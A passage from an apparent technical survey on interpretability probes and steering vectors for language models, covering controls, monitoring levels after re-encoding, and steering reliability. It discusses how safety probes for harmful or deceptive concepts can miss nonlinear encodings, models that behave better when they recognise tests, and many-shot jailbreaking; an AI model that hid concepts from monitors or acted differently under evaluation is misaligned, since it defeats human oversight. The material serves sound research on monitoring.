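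The gap in AUROC between a linear and a nonlinear probe can understate how badly the linear probe does on some inputs. In the mixed code from the first section, the best linear probe has an AUROC of (1 + q)/2, where q is the share of inputs with the linear code. If a further coordinate records which code each text has, a nonlinear probe can classify every text correctly, so the gap is (1 − q)/2, or 0.10 for q = 0.8. Without that coordinate, two of the four corners are ambiguous. For example, (1, −1) means harmful in the linear code and harmless in the product code. Ranking the corners by their probability of being harmful gives the best possible AUROC, which is (3 + q)/4 when q is at least one half. For q = 0.8 this is 0.95, so the gap is only 0.05, although the linear probe is at chance on a fifth of the inputs.

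The measured gap also depends on which nonlinear probe the researcher picks. In the agreement task from the previous section, Lee and Kondor tested whether a subject and a verb agree in number, using 60 scores from simpler linear probes as input. A full quadratic function of these scores had an AUROC of at least 0.995 on its training data but only 0.82 to 0.87 on new data. A researcher who tried only this probe would have measured a little over half the gap found with the single product of two linear scores.

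Their paper also has an example closer to safety monitoring. The label, "policy mismatch", covers both compliance with a harmful request and refusal of a harmless one, and the probe's inputs are a score for the risk of the prompt and a score for refusal in the response. The linear probe had an AUROC of 0.906, which would look good without a nonlinear comparison, but the product of the two scores had an AUROC of 0.976. If all four combinations of risk and refusal were equally common, a linear probe's AUROC would be near 0.5, so the 0.906 probably reflects how unevenly the combinations occur in the data.

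### Random labels and untrained networks

A probe can score well by learning the task itself, even if the activations don't encode the concept. To check for this, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed the control task, in which the researcher trains the same kind of probe on the same activations but with random labels. The probe's selectivity is the real score minus the control score.

In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Nadaf (2026) trained small neural networks as probes to read the answers to simple word tasks from the activations of six open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. One task was to name an object's colour, and the score was the share of held-out objects whose colour was among the probe's ten highest-ranked answers. The probes scored between 0.82 and 0.88 on all six models, but control probes, for which Nadaf shuffled which colour went with which object, scored between 0.88 and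 0.99. There are so few common colours that a probe can include them all in its top ten whatever the object, so a high score doesn't show that the probe read the colour from the activations.

The control can also support a probe's result. When the task was to give the first letter of a word, the probe on the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-9B scored 0.912 and its control scored 0.346, so the selectivity was 0.57. The colour result is not evidence for or against linear encoding, because a control score near 0.9 leaves hardly any room for a real signal to show. Testing colour would require a stricter measure, such as whether the top answer is correct.

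The other control runs the same probe on a network with the same architecture and random weights. Kutluozen and colleagues had already shown in a simulation that a linear probe can succeed on a wide untrained network, and they repeated the comparison on real vision models. They drew 10,000 scenes in each of two styles, underwater and Wild West, with four people and two animals in each scene. They then trained linear probes on the activations of DINOv3-B/16, a vision transformer from Meta, to predict the 12 numbers that specify the positions of the people and animals. They scored the probes by R², the share of the variation in the positions that the probe predicts, so 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average.

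| Network | R², same penalty for both | R², penalty tuned for each |
|---|---|---|
| Trained DINOv3-B/16 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Same architecture, random weights | 0.33 | 0.66 |

The penalty discourages large weights in the probe. Activations vary much less in the untrained network, so its probe needs larger weights, and a penalty that suits the trained network restricts them too much. Training seems to add 0.55 to R² when both probes use the same penalty, but it adds 0.25 when the penalty is tuned separately for each network. Researchers should therefore tune the control probe on the untrained network as carefully as the probe on the trained one.

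The untrained network did worst on small objects. With the shared penalty, its R² was 0.41 for people and 0.17 for animals, compared with 0.89 and 0.87 for the trained network. On 3D Shapes, a dataset of simple rendered objects, both networks scored 0.96. Kutluozen and colleagues also probed the raw pixels of the scenes, shrunk to 32 by 32, and got an R² of 0.995, higher than for the trained network. The positions were therefore linearly readable before any network had processed the image. This resembles the Othello result, where a probe on the raw move record was the baseline for a probe on activations.

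Even an untrained transformer passes along which words are present in a text, so a "harmfulness" probe could succeed just by learning a list of words. Such a probe might still be an adequate monitor, but there would be little reason to expect that steering along its direction, or deleting that direction, would change what the model does.

### Holding out combinations of factors

A probe can pass both controls and still have learned the concept in only one context, like the "factuality" direction that reversed on opposite day. To check for this, the researcher labels each text for the concept and for other factors that might matter, such as topic, format or language. The researcher then trains the probe on some combinations of these labels and tests it on the rest.

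Kutluozen and colleagues ran three versions of this test. In the mildest, they left half of the combinations of two factors, such as certain sizes with certain colours, out of training, but kept every value of each factor. R² fell by at most 0.01 on three datasets for probes on the trained DINOv3. The untrained network also scored 0.96 on the unseen combinations of 3D Shapes, so a probe that passes this test still needs to be compared with an untrained baseline.

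The probes transferred less well to a new visual style. The researchers fitted them on underwater scenes and tested them on Wild West scenes, and vice versa. The average correlation between predicted and true positions fell from 0.91 to 0.65 for the trained network and from 0.51 to 0.23 for the untrained one. The directions transferred in part, but the scale of the predictions didn't. R² was as low as −58.8 without correction. After the researchers rescaled the predictions on half of the new scenes, it was 0.16 for one pairing of styles and 0.31 for the reverse. The deception probe's threshold failed on trained lies in much the same way.

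They also used drawings of faces to train probes on part of a factor's range and test them outside it. Outside its training range, the probe for face size had an R² of 0.96 on the trained network and 0.20 on the untrained one. For skin hue, R² was negative on both networks. One concept may pass this test while another fails at the same layer, so a result for one concept is weak evidence about others.

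### Changing the direction and watching the behaviour

The tests so far show whether someone can read the concept from the activations. To find out whether the model uses it, the researcher adds the direction to the activations, or removes each activation's component along it, and checks the output. Repeating this with a random direction of the same length provides a control. If removing the tested direction changes the behaviour and removing a random one doesn't, the model relies on something along the tested direction. If removing the tested direction changes nothing, the model may ignore it or have the same information elsewhere.

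More surprisingly, steering can work where decoding fails. Nadaf built vectors for 12 tasks, such as naming a country's capital. Each vector was the average activation at the last token of prompts with worked examples, minus the average for prompts without them. Nadaf added the vector to new prompts without examples and measured how often the model answered correctly. Nadaf decoded with the logit lens, which applies the model's output layer to an activation from an earlier layer and ranks the possible next tokens. Decoding counted as successful if the correct answer was among the top ten tokens more than 10% of the time at the best layer, and steering counted as successful if the model answered correctly more than 10% of the time.

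Across 12 tasks and six models, steering and decoding both succeeded in 58 of 72 cases and both failed in one. Only steering succeeded in ten cases, and only decoding in three. On the capitals task, the gap between the two methods was largest in the base version of Llama-3.1-8B. Adding the vector at layer 4 gave the right capital 88.0% of the time, but the logit lens had the capital among its top ten only 5.6% of the time. Nadaf also reports a lower average of 66.5% for steering on this task.

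Steering vectors worked best in about layers 2 to 8, while the logit lens could usually read answers only after layer 28. The lens tests for a specific answer, such as "Paris", but the steering vector is the same for every country, so it can't contain the answer. It probably works like an instruction to give the capital, which the remaining layers then look up. Nadaf reaches a similar interpretation.

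The logit lens is also a fixed decoder, and a fitted linear probe might do better. Nadaf tried small neural networks, which decoded the answer in five of the ten cases where steering worked but the logit lens failed. For capitals in Llama-3.1-8B, the correct answer was in the small network's top ten predictions for 39.6% of held-out countries, 27 points above its control. Nadaf treats the other five cases as undecodable by every method tried. But three of them are the object-colour task, where the control shows that the measure can't detect a signal, and a fourth is the synonym task, which has only 88 word pairs to learn from. The evidence that steering can work without any decodable information is therefore much weaker than the evidence that it can work where the logit lens fails.

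Shukla's *Behavior Is Not Representation* found that steering vectors can change a model's behaviour without matching the sparse dictionary latents for their concepts. Shukla used four methods at five layers to make steering vectors for 950 concepts in Gemma-2-2B-IT, a small Google model, then decomposed each vector into the dictionary's latents. The latent for the intended concept was among the top 20 at most 0.4% of the time, no better than chance. The vectors with the largest effect on behaviour were nearly perpendicular to the latents for their concepts. The dictionary may have lacked a good latent for some concepts, but the result is still a reason not to assume that a successful steering vector is the model's own direction for the concept.

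### Five levels of monitoring

A probe that passes all these tests can fail later, because further training or editing may change how the model encodes the concept. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, sorts checks into five levels by how much of the original linear probe the researcher keeps. Level 1 reuses the original probe. Level 2 refits a linear probe on the changed model at the same layer, and level 3 fits a nonlinear probe there. Level 4 allows any probe at another layer of the same model. Level 5 uses a separate model that reads the input or output.

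| Original probe | Refitted linear | Refitted nonlinear | Another layer | Another model | What it means |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | Pass | Pass | – | – | The concept is still readable along the original direction |
| Fail | Pass | Pass | – | – | Re-encoding: the concept has a new direction, and refitting restores linear methods |
| Fail | Fail | Pass | – | – | The concept is present at this layer in a nonlinear code |
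| Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass | – | The concept is in the model, but the probes at this layer missed it or the layer lacks it |
| Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass | The text reveals the concept, but nothing shows that the monitored model represents it |
| Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail | No evidence of the concept, which is weaker than evidence of its absence |

A dash marks a check that isn't needed for the diagnosis. After erasure, the image classifier from the first section fits the third row. If a linear probe passes where a nonlinear one fails, the nonlinear probe has probably overfitted, and giving it more data or fewer weights should help.

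The fourth row is ambiguous, but it helps to know whether the successful layer is earlier or later. A transformer computes its later activations from the activations of all tokens at the current layer. If a probe finds the concept at a later layer, the current layer must contain the information too, perhaps at a different token or in a form that the nonlinear probe couldn't read. If probes find it only at an earlier layer, the information may have been lost before the current layer.

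Levels 2 to 4 all require labelled activations from the changed model. For harmful requests, a researcher can easily get these by running existing labelled prompts through the changed model. For a hidden goal, there may be no reliable labels, so a refitted probe could be impossible to build even if it would work in principle.

### Running the tests on the product code

Suppose that a model first uses the linear code h = (y, c), where y is the concept and c is the context, and that the builder fits a probe with weights (1, 0), which reads y. If the model then changes to the product code h = (c, yc), the same probe reads c.

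| Test | Result on the product code |
|---|---|
| Original linear probe | AUROC 0.5 |
| Refitted linear probe | AUROC 0.5 |
| Quadratic probe h₁h₂ | AUROC 1.0 |
| Linear probe after one ReLU layer | AUROC 1.0 |
| Linear probe trained on three corners, tested on the fourth | Always wrong |
| Adding the difference of means | No effect, because it is the zero vector |

Lee and Kondor hid the same code in a random 64-dimensional activation. A linear probe had a balanced accuracy of 0.501, and a full quadratic probe had 1.000.

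Testing a linear probe on a held-out corner distinguishes an XOR code from a linear one without a nonlinear probe. Under the XOR code, a line can get at most three of the four corners right, so a line that fits the three training corners must get the fourth wrong. Under the linear code, the line with the widest margin between the three training corners also gets the fourth right. A test set drawn only from the training corners would miss this difference, because the probe would score perfectly under either code.

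If the random-label control gives each corner a random label, the quadratic probe has zero selectivity because it can fit any labeling perfectly. There are 16 ways to label four corners as harmful or harmless. A line can produce 14 of them, all except the concept and its opposite, while a full quadratic function can produce all 16. The quadratic probe's AUROC of 1.0 on the real labels shows that the activation determines y, but the probe may have done a multiplication that the model never did.

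When a linear probe can read y after the ReLU layer, the network has done the multiplication rather than the probe. But a few ReLU units with random weights would also make every labelling of the four corners linearly readable, so the researcher needs the untrained-network control here too. If the trained layer does no better than a random one, only an intervention can show whether the model uses y.

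### What a failed search leaves open

A successful probe shows that the information is present, but a failed one only rules out codes that the probe could have found with the data it had. For example, with a second context variable d, also ±1, the activation could be h = (c, d, ycd). The harmful and harmless classes then have the same average on every coordinate and on every product of two coordinates, so a quadratic probe has no difference in averages to use. The product of all three coordinates still equals y. Lee and Kondor tested synthetic labels that need a polynomial of degree N, for every N from 2 to 8. Probes of degree N − 1 stayed at chance, while probes of degree N scored at least 0.985 on new points.

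Trying every degree is impractical because a full cubic function of a 4,096-dimensional activation has about 11 billion coefficients, far more than any set of labelled examples could determine. Even a probe of the right degree can fail. In the subject–verb task, probes on the raw activations, including one that could represent products between the two tokens, scored 20 to 32 points of AUROC below a single product of simpler probes' scores. A researcher who had tried only raw activations might have concluded that they contained little information about agreement.

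The Goodfire researchers don't claim that their levels cover every possible encoding. They point out that a model could spread a concept over higher-order interactions with several other variables, or over several layers or token positions. The extreme case is the cryptographic trigger in Haralambiev's theorem, which probe experiments alone can't rule out.

A researcher can measure how sensitive a search is by adding an artificial product code to a known share of real activations and checking whether the same probes, with the same amount of data, find it. If the probes find the artificial code when it affects 10% of texts but miss it at 2%, their failure on the real concept is decent evidence against a product code of similar strength in 10% of texts or more. Their failure is no evidence against a weaker code or one of a different form.

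## Steering with a fixed direction

Steering changes a model's activations, whereas a monitor only reads them. Steering therefore depends on the adding claim, which is that adding one fixed vector to the activation changes the concept in the model's output. Developers like the method because it needs only a few hundred examples and doesn't change the model's weights.

### Building a steering vector

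Braun gives a full recipe for Llama 2 7B Chat. It starts from two-option questions about a behaviour, such as whether the model would rather have 10 dollars now or 100 dollars in a week. Each question goes through the model twice, once with the letter of the impatient answer appended and once with the letter of the patient one. Braun records the activation at that letter after layer 13 of 32. The steering vector s is the average difference over n = 250 questions:

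s = (1/n) Σ (hᵢ⁺ − hᵢ⁻) = μ₊ − μ₋

This is the difference between the two sets' means, so the pairing doesn't affect the vector. Pairing does guarantee that both sets contain the same questions, so the questions' topic and length cancel. Any other difference between the copies remains in the vector, including the answer letter if the impatient answer is usually (B).

Braun steers by adding αs to the output of layer 13 at every step of generation, where α is the steering strength. With α = 1, this moves an activation at the negative mean to the positive mean.

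For open-ended behaviours, which have no answer letter, Bas and Novak (2025, *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*) wrote five prompts that elicit a behaviour and five that elicit its opposite, and combined each with 20 questions. They then took the difference between the two sets' average activations at layer 15 of Llama 3.1 8B.

Some researchers add the vector at every prompt token and others only at the latest token. They usually add it at a layer near the middle of the model, but *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) shows that this can fail. Billa built a vector to shift Gemma 2 2B's answers from London to Paris. Adding it at layer 22 of 26 made the model continue "Big Ben is located in" with "the heart of Paris, France", but adding it at layer 13 had no effect.

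### Two safety uses

Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Vectors*, used difference-of-means vectors for character traits such as evil, sycophancy and a tendency to hallucinate. Subtracting a trait's vector while the model runs reduces the trait, but can also make the model less capable. The researchers also used the vectors during fine-tuning. When training data makes a model more sycophantic as a side effect, they counter this by adding the sycophancy vector while the model trains. The vector already supplies the shift needed to fit the data, so training puts less pressure on the weights to produce it. The developer then removes the vector before deployment.

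The other use is for models that behave better when they recognise a test. Hua, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act Like They Are Deployed*, trained a model to write type hints (optional labels in Python code) when it believed it was being tested. They then added a vector for "deployed rather than tested", and the model wrote code as it would in deployment, even when the prompt contained a cue it had learned to associate with tests. They built the vector from the model as it was before this training, which matters because an evaluator who suspects that a model has learned to recognise tests may have no labelled examples of the new behaviour.

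### The assumption that every input moves the same way

Let m(h) be the strength of the behaviour that the rest of the network produces from activation h. For Braun, it is the logit of the answer that shows the behaviour minus the logit of the other answer. Steering with one vector assumes that

m(h + αs) − m(h)

is positive, and roughly equal, for every input. This would hold exactly if the rest of the network read the concept as a weighted sum, m(h) = w·h. The change would then be α(w·s), which doesn't depend on the input.

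In the product code, h = (c, yc) and the concept is the product of the coordinates, so m(h) = h₁h₂. Adding α along the second coordinate changes m by αh₁ = αc, which pushes towards y = c. With α = 2, the harmless text at (1, −1) moves to (1, 1) and becomes harmful, while the harmful text at (−1, −1) moves to (−1, 1) and becomes harmless. The vector flips two of the four cases, but the average of m over the four corners stays zero, so an engineer who checked only the average would conclude that the vector does nothing.

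In this code the true difference of means is zero, but an engineer estimating it from 250 pairs wouldn't get exactly zero. Each paired difference is (0, 2) or (0, −2), depending on the context, and their average would typically have a length of about 0.1. If the engineer then rescales the vector to a standard length, as many implementations do, it looks like any other steering vector, but its direction depends on which context happened to be slightly more common in the sample.

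In the mixed code, a share q of inputs has the linear code, and the resulting steering vector works on average. It points along the first coordinate and moves every linearly coded input the right way. For the other inputs, it changes m by an amount proportional to yc, which has the wrong sign half the time, so a share (1 − q)/2 of all inputs moves the wrong way.

Context dependence could also make steering during training backfire. Suppose the training data rewards a trait that has the product code. In the context c = −1, ordinary fine-tuning has to move the second coordinate from 1 to −1, a shift of −2. If the developer adds (0, 2) during training, the coordinate starts at 3, so the weights have to learn a shift of −4. When the developer removes the vector, the coordinate is −3, and the trait is three times as strong in this context as it would have been without steering. In the context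 c = +1, the method works perfectly.

### How often steering moves an input the wrong way

Braun measured the effect of steering vectors on 36 behaviours, with 500 test questions each. The vectors worked on average, but steering made the intended answer less likely for about a third of all questions. That share ranged from 3% to 50% across behaviours. It was about half for the six least steerable behaviours, so the vectors did no better than chance at shifting answers in the intended direction.

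If context dependence were the only cause, a wrong-way share of one third would mean q = 1/3, so two thirds of inputs would have a nonlinear code. But Tan and colleagues, whom Braun cites, traced part of the effect to models' preference for particular answer tokens, such as "A" over "B". They also found that the same behaviours were hard to steer in Llama 2 7B Chat and Qwen 14B Chat, so the problem seems to lie more in the behaviour or its dataset than in the model.

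Braun tried building the vectors from seven kinds of training prompts, some with explicit instructions or worked examples, and none clearly beat the others. Depending on the kind of prompt, steering had the opposite of the intended effect on 29% to 43% of questions.

Bas and Novak compared steering with telling the model how to behave, across 50 behaviours. GPT-4.1 scored how strongly each response showed the behaviour, from 0 to 100.

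| Type of behaviour | Steering | Prompting the same model |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misalignment (such as deception or sycophancy) | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Personas (such as a pirate or a vegan advocate) | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures | 51.4 | 89.1 |

The behaviours that steering handles well include those that matter most for safety, but the steered responses were much worse. Average relevance was 44.0 with steering and about 80 with prompting, and coherence fell from about 88 to 49.3. This is partly because a large steering strength α ruins the text even when the direction is good.

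A vector meant to suppress evaluation awareness gives false reassurance if it fails on some inputs. Suppose a model misbehaves on 5% of prompts when it believes it is deployed and never when it believes it is being tested. If the vector works on a random two thirds of prompts, the evaluator would measure a rate of 3.3%. If the misbehaviour occurs only in contexts where the vector fails, the evaluator would measure zero. An evaluator should therefore measure the vector's effect separately for each type of test, using a behaviour known to differ between testing and deployment.

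### Predicting which vectors will work

Braun found that two measures predict steering success. The first is class separation, the gap between the two class means along the steering direction divided by the classes' typical spread. The second is directional agreement, the average cosine similarity between each paired difference hᵢ⁺ − hᵢ⁻ and the steering vector. (Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones.) Behaviours that scored higher on either measure had larger average effects and fewer wrong-way questions. The engineer could correctly predict trouble with the product code from either measure, since the paired differences point in opposite directions and their average agreement with a vector from 250 pairs would be only about 0.05.

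Directional agreement is less useful for comparing two vectors for the same behaviour. Adding instructions to the training prompts raised the agreement considerably, and vectors from as few as 10 pairs were then nearly identical to vectors from the full data. Yet these vectors steered no better. The instructions probably add the same large shift to every pair.

Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, found that separation predicts steering success well, but Bas and Novak found no relationship.

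| | Braun | Bhattarai and Alhanai | Bas and Novak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Llama 2 7B Chat | Six Qwen, Gemma and Llama models, 3 to 14 billion parameters | Llama 3.1 8B |
| Behaviours | 36 | 38 | 50 |
| Separation | Gap between means along the vector, divided by spread | Squared length of the vector, divided by total variance | Average difference between positive and negative examples |
| Success | Change in the logits of two answers | Change in the logits of two answers per unit of α | Judge's score for free text |
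| Result | Significant correlation | r = 0.76 | r = −0.045 |

The studies differ in both measurements, so they don't directly contradict each other. Bas and Novak don't divide by the spread, and their description doesn't make clear whether they compare activations or trait scores. They also use the score after steering, not the change that steering caused, so a trait the model already shows would count as a success.

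The positive results have a weakness too, since they may partly reflect the length of the vectors. Bhattarai and Alhanai's measure of separation rises with a vector's length, and so should success per unit of α, because doubling the length doubles the push at the same α. Length can't be the whole explanation, because directional agreement ignores it and still correlated with success at 0.63 to 0.82 in each of their six models. The correlation between separation and success also hardly changed when they controlled for layer or dataset (0.74 in both cases). Overall, separation is a good guide to steering on multiple-choice questions, but it is unclear whether it helps for free text, which most safety uses involve.

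Separation along the steering vector also differs from separation along a fitted probe. Braun trained linear classifiers on the same data and found almost no overlap between the classes, even for the least steerable behaviours. This does not show that the concepts are linearly readable but not steerable, because Braun fitted and plotted the classifiers on the same 1,000 activations. In 4,096 dimensions, a linear classifier can almost always separate 1,000 points perfectly, whatever their labels.

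Billa proposed a third predictor, the accuracy of the logit lens, and tested it on 24 simple concepts with two possible answers, such as the continent of a country. On five models, the rank correlation between the logit lens's peak accuracy across layers and the largest steering effect was 0.86 to 0.91. Part of this correlation comes from concepts where both the accuracy and the steering effect were near zero. Without those concepts, it was 0.50 to 0.52 on two of the smaller models and 0.84 to 0.93 on three others. Across concepts with different formats and numbers of answers, the correlation was 0.18 and not significant.

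Concepts that a small neural network can decode but the logit lens can't can still be linearly readable, along directions that the output layer doesn't use. In Billa's experiments, a trained linear probe was more than 93% accurate at every layer, including early layers where steering had no effect. Billa says that the difference of means fails on these concepts and describes them as nonlinearly encoded, but the probe results are evidence against that description.

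This predictor also seems to conflict with Nadaf's results, in which steering worked best long before the logit lens could decode the answer. This is probably because Billa's vector pushes towards one word, such as "Paris", so it has to line up with the output layer, while Nadaf's vectors act more like instructions. Vectors for refusal or sycophancy are probably closer to instructions, so a poor logit-lens score is a weak reason to give up on them.

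### Methods that drop the single straight direction

Wurgaft and colleagues used manifold steering to move activations along the circle of weekdays. They compressed the activations to 64 dimensions, averaged them for each value of the concept and fitted a smooth curve through the averages. They then steered the model along the curve and along a straight line, and compared its outputs with those it produces without intervention. On Llama 3.1 8B, steering along the curve kept outputs on average 2.8 times closer to the unsteered outputs than steering along the line, across tasks about weekdays, months, letters and ages.

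Both paths start and end at the same points, so the method only improves the points in between. This matters if an engineer wants a moderate amount of a trait, but less for turning a behaviour fully on or off. The method also needs a concept with several known values in order, and it isn't obvious that deception has them. It doesn't solve context dependence either. In the product code, the harmful and harmless averages are the same point, so there is no curve to fit between them.

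*Curveball Steering* (Raval, Song and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method better suited to that case. The method uses polynomial kernel PCA, which re-describes each activation by a small number of coordinates built from products of the original ones. It computes the difference of class means in these new coordinates and takes a step of size α along it. It then finds an activation that approximately matches the result and adds back whatever part of the original activation the new coordinates missed. The same step therefore changes the activation differently for different inputs.

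For the product code, the new coordinates would include h₁h₂, which is the concept itself, so the class means would differ. Returning to an ordinary activation is harder. The corners (1, 1) and (−1, −1) are equally close to the harmless corner (1, −1), and both have the right product, but (−1, −1) has it because the context has changed, not the concept.

Raval and colleagues tested two small models, Llama 3.2 1B and Phi-3.5-mini. The upper half of the table shows the increase in the probability of the intended answer, and the lower half shows the increase in a judge's score out of 100.

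| Behaviour | Llama, curveball | Llama, vector | Phi, curveball | Phi, vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power-seeking | 47% | 16% | 14.9% | 2.9% |
| Wealth-seeking | 28% | 15% | 6.7% | 2.3% |
| Self-awareness | 24% | 14% | 25.4% | 0.6% |
| Accepting correction | 17% | 21% | 93.4% | 2.1% |
| Excitement | 37.9 | 41.4 | 90 | 90 |
| Humour | 28.2 | 54.9 | 75 | 85 |
| Rudeness | 26.1 | 85.7 | 100 | 61 |
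| Sadness | 19.5 | 15.4 | 100 | 85 |

Curveball steering beat linear steering in seven of the eight multiple-choice comparisons. In free text it won three, lost four and tied one, so the abstract's claim that it consistently outperforms linear steering is too strong. The ordinary vector's near-zero effects on Phi also suggest a badly tuned baseline, since the same kind of vector raised that model's free-text scores by 61 to 90 points. Curveball steering also used more data, with 8,000 to 10,000 generated conversations per dataset, compared with a few hundred examples for an ordinary vector.

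Their most useful finding may have come from splitting the activations that lacked a behaviour into clusters and computing a separate steering vector for each. For the Llama model's tendency to accept correction, these vectors pointed in clearly different directions from the overall vector and fell into groups of their own, as we would expect if the steering direction depended on context. This suggests keeping one vector per context, instead of a single fixed one, and using a linear probe to choose between them, which would take little compute. In the product code, the first coordinate gives the context, so a probe on it could choose between (0, 2) and (0, −2). An engineer has to find the relevant context first, and the researchers didn't test whether separate vectors steer better.

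Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering*, explain why steering is unreliable. They assume that each concept has a fixed direction but drop the assumption that unrelated concepts have perpendicular directions. For each input, they define an axis that runs from its activation to the activation of the same input with an added instruction to express the concept. A general steering vector has a part along this axis and a part perpendicular to it. The perpendicular part mixes in other concepts and can help or hinder the target concept, depending on its direction. They argue that an engineer can estimate the size of this part but can't reliably predict whether it will help.

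Their experiments used 100 concepts in Gemma 2B and Llama 2 7B Chat. In Gemma, shrinking the perpendicular part made the concept appear only at higher steering strengths, but the text also stayed coherent up to higher strengths. Inputs with similar axes didn't respond similarly to the same vector (correlation −0.034), which fits their claim about unpredictability, but pure noise would produce the same result. They don't offer a steering method that could be compared with adding a vector. Finding an input's axis requires a prompt that already makes the model express the concept, and an engineer who has such a prompt may not need to steer.

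Overlapping directions can't fully explain the variation across inputs either. If the later layers were linear, adding a vector would have the same effect on every input, however much the concept directions overlapped. The variation has to come from nonlinear processing in those layers. Unreliable steering is therefore weak evidence about how a concept is encoded at the layer where the engineer adds the vector.

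### Different vectors with the same effect

*On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (Venkatesh and Kurapath, 2026) argues that a steering vector's effect on behaviour isn't enough to establish that the model represents the concept as that vector. For a small push, adding αv to an activation changes the output logits by approximately αJv, where the matrix J describes how sensitive each logit is to each coordinate of the activation. If Jv₀ = 0 for some nonzero vector v₀, then adding any multiple of v₀ to v leaves αJv unchanged, so infinitely many vectors produce approximately the same behaviour.

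The proof doesn't show that the two vectors are equivalent on every prompt. J changes from prompt to prompt, so v₀ could have no effect on one prompt but some effect on another. J also has many more rows than columns, so there may be no direction with exactly zero effect. It is more plausible that many directions have effects too small to notice.

Their first experiment supports this version. They built vectors for five traits, such as formality and truthfulness, in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 3B, and added a random perpendicular vector of length 1 to each. The trait scores changed by an average of 0.12 to 0.13 standard deviations, which is negligible by the usual convention. But most random directions have little effect in a space with thousands of dimensions, so the result mainly shows that steering tolerates noise.

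Braun's comparison of seven kinds of training prompt is stronger evidence, because each vector in it came from a serious attempt to capture the behaviour. The cosine similarity between vectors for the same behaviour ranged from 0.07 to 0.86, so some were almost perpendicular, yet they worked about equally well on average and tended to succeed and fail on the same behaviours. However, they often differed on which questions they moved the right way, and for some pairs of prompt types, the effects on individual questions were negatively correlated.

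Suppose the activation is h = (y, u), where y is the concept and u = ±1 is an unrelated fact that the rest of the network ignores. Adding (2, 0) or (2, 5) then has exactly the same effect on behaviour. As a probe, (2, 0) reads y perfectly, but (2, 5) gives the score 2y + 5u, which mostly follows u and has an AUROC of only 0.75 for y. Projecting (2, 5) out of the activations would also leave y perfectly readable. An engineer who has validated a vector by steering therefore needs to validate it again before using it in a monitor or to erase a concept.

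The same problem affects how we interpret the behaviour. If a vector for evaluation awareness stops a model from writing that it might be in a test, the vector may have changed what the model represents about its situation, or only its tendency to mention tests. Hua and colleagues' type hints are a better check than the model's remarks, because the model had learned to use them when it believed it was under evaluation. But a vector could also suppress type hints directly, so it helps to confirm that the steered model still writes them when the prompt asks for them.

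## Why the effect of steering is not proportional to its strength

Steering replaces an activation h with h + αs, where s is the steering vector, so doubling the strength α doubles the shift in the activation. The model's behaviour rarely changes in proportion, because the later layers, the normalization steps that rescale each activation, and the softmax that turns the model's final scores into probabilities are all nonlinear. The effect can therefore start slowly, jump, level off or reverse even when the steered layer encodes the concept perfectly linearly, so a disproportionate effect is not by itself evidence against linear encoding.

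### From log-odds to probability

The model gives each possible next token a logit (a score), and the softmax makes each token's probability proportional to e raised to its logit. If "Yes" and "No" are the only options, the log-odds of "Yes", ln(p/(1 − p)), equal the "Yes" logit minus the "No" logit. Suppose steering adds a constant a to the log-odds per unit of α, for every input. This is the adding claim in its strongest form, but the probability is still

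p = σ(b + aα),

where b is the log-odds without steering and σ is the S-shaped (sigmoid) function from logistic regression.

Suppose the model answers "Yes" 1% of the time, so b is about −4.6, and let a = 2. At α = 1, 2, 3 and 4, the probability is 6.9%, 36%, 80% and 97%. The four steps add about 6, 29, 45 and 17 percentage points, even though each adds 2 to the log-odds. If the model starts at 0.01% on another prompt, the same strengths give 0.07%, 0.5%, 3.9% and 23%. A strength of 3 would look like a success on the first prompt and a failure on the second, and the average over many prompts would rise more gradually than the curve for any single prompt.

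Many safety uses of steering aim instead to make a rare behaviour rarer. Subtracting 2 from the log-odds lowers a probability of 1% to 0.14%. In a test with 200 responses, the expected count falls from 2 to 0.3, which is hard to distinguish from chance, although adding 2 to the log-odds would raise a probability of 36% to 80%. For rare behaviours with a fixed answer format, comparing log-odds is better than counting responses.

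Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, tested the sigmoid on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They asked the model whether it would say statements that fit personas such as a psychopath or a moral nihilist, with 1,000 yes-or-no questions per persona. "Yes" was the persona's answer to half of them, so a general push towards "Yes" couldn't explain the results. They also put up to 128 sample answers from the persona before the question, as in many-shot jailbreaking, an attack that wears down a model's safety training with a long run of examples. Their formula for the log-odds of the persona's answer is

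b + aα + γNᵏ,

where N is the number of examples, γ scales their effect, and k is less than 1, so each further example counts for less. They fitted the four constants on some steering strengths and predicted the model's behaviour at others. Averaged over five personas, the correlation between predicted and observed probabilities was 0.98.

Under the formula, if b = −6, a = 1, γ = 1 and k = 1/2, an unsteered model becomes more likely than not to give a harmful persona's answer after 36 examples. Steering away from the persona with α = −2 raises that number to 64, which delays the attack but doesn't stop it. An engineer who chose α by testing short prompts would see almost no persona answers and could conclude that the problem was solved.

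The results of Bigelow and colleagues show that a constant push on the log-odds is a good approximation in the middle of the curve, but they are weaker evidence about the low end, where most safety-relevant behaviours lie. Bigelow and colleagues fitted averages over many questions, and they restricted most of the analysis to strengths at which the behaviour changed steadily in one direction (−3 to 3 for three of the personas and −1.5 to 1.5 for the other two). Any smooth curve that climbs from near 0 to near 1 resembles a sigmoid, and the difference between 0.1% and 1% barely affects a correlation between probabilities.

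The same vector can also have different effects at different points in one answer, because a token's probability before steering varies. Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026), in *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, used reinforcement learning to train a vector at the last layer of Qwen2.5-Math-7B that made the model better at maths. They added it at every token, but its effect on probabilities was concentrated on the first token of the answer, where it mostly promoted the word "To". This is probably because "To" is a plausible way to start an answer but an implausible way to continue most sentences, so a similar increase in its logit raises its probability a lot at the start and very little elsewhere. Putting "To" at the start of the answer without steering gave about 75% of the vector's gain in accuracy.

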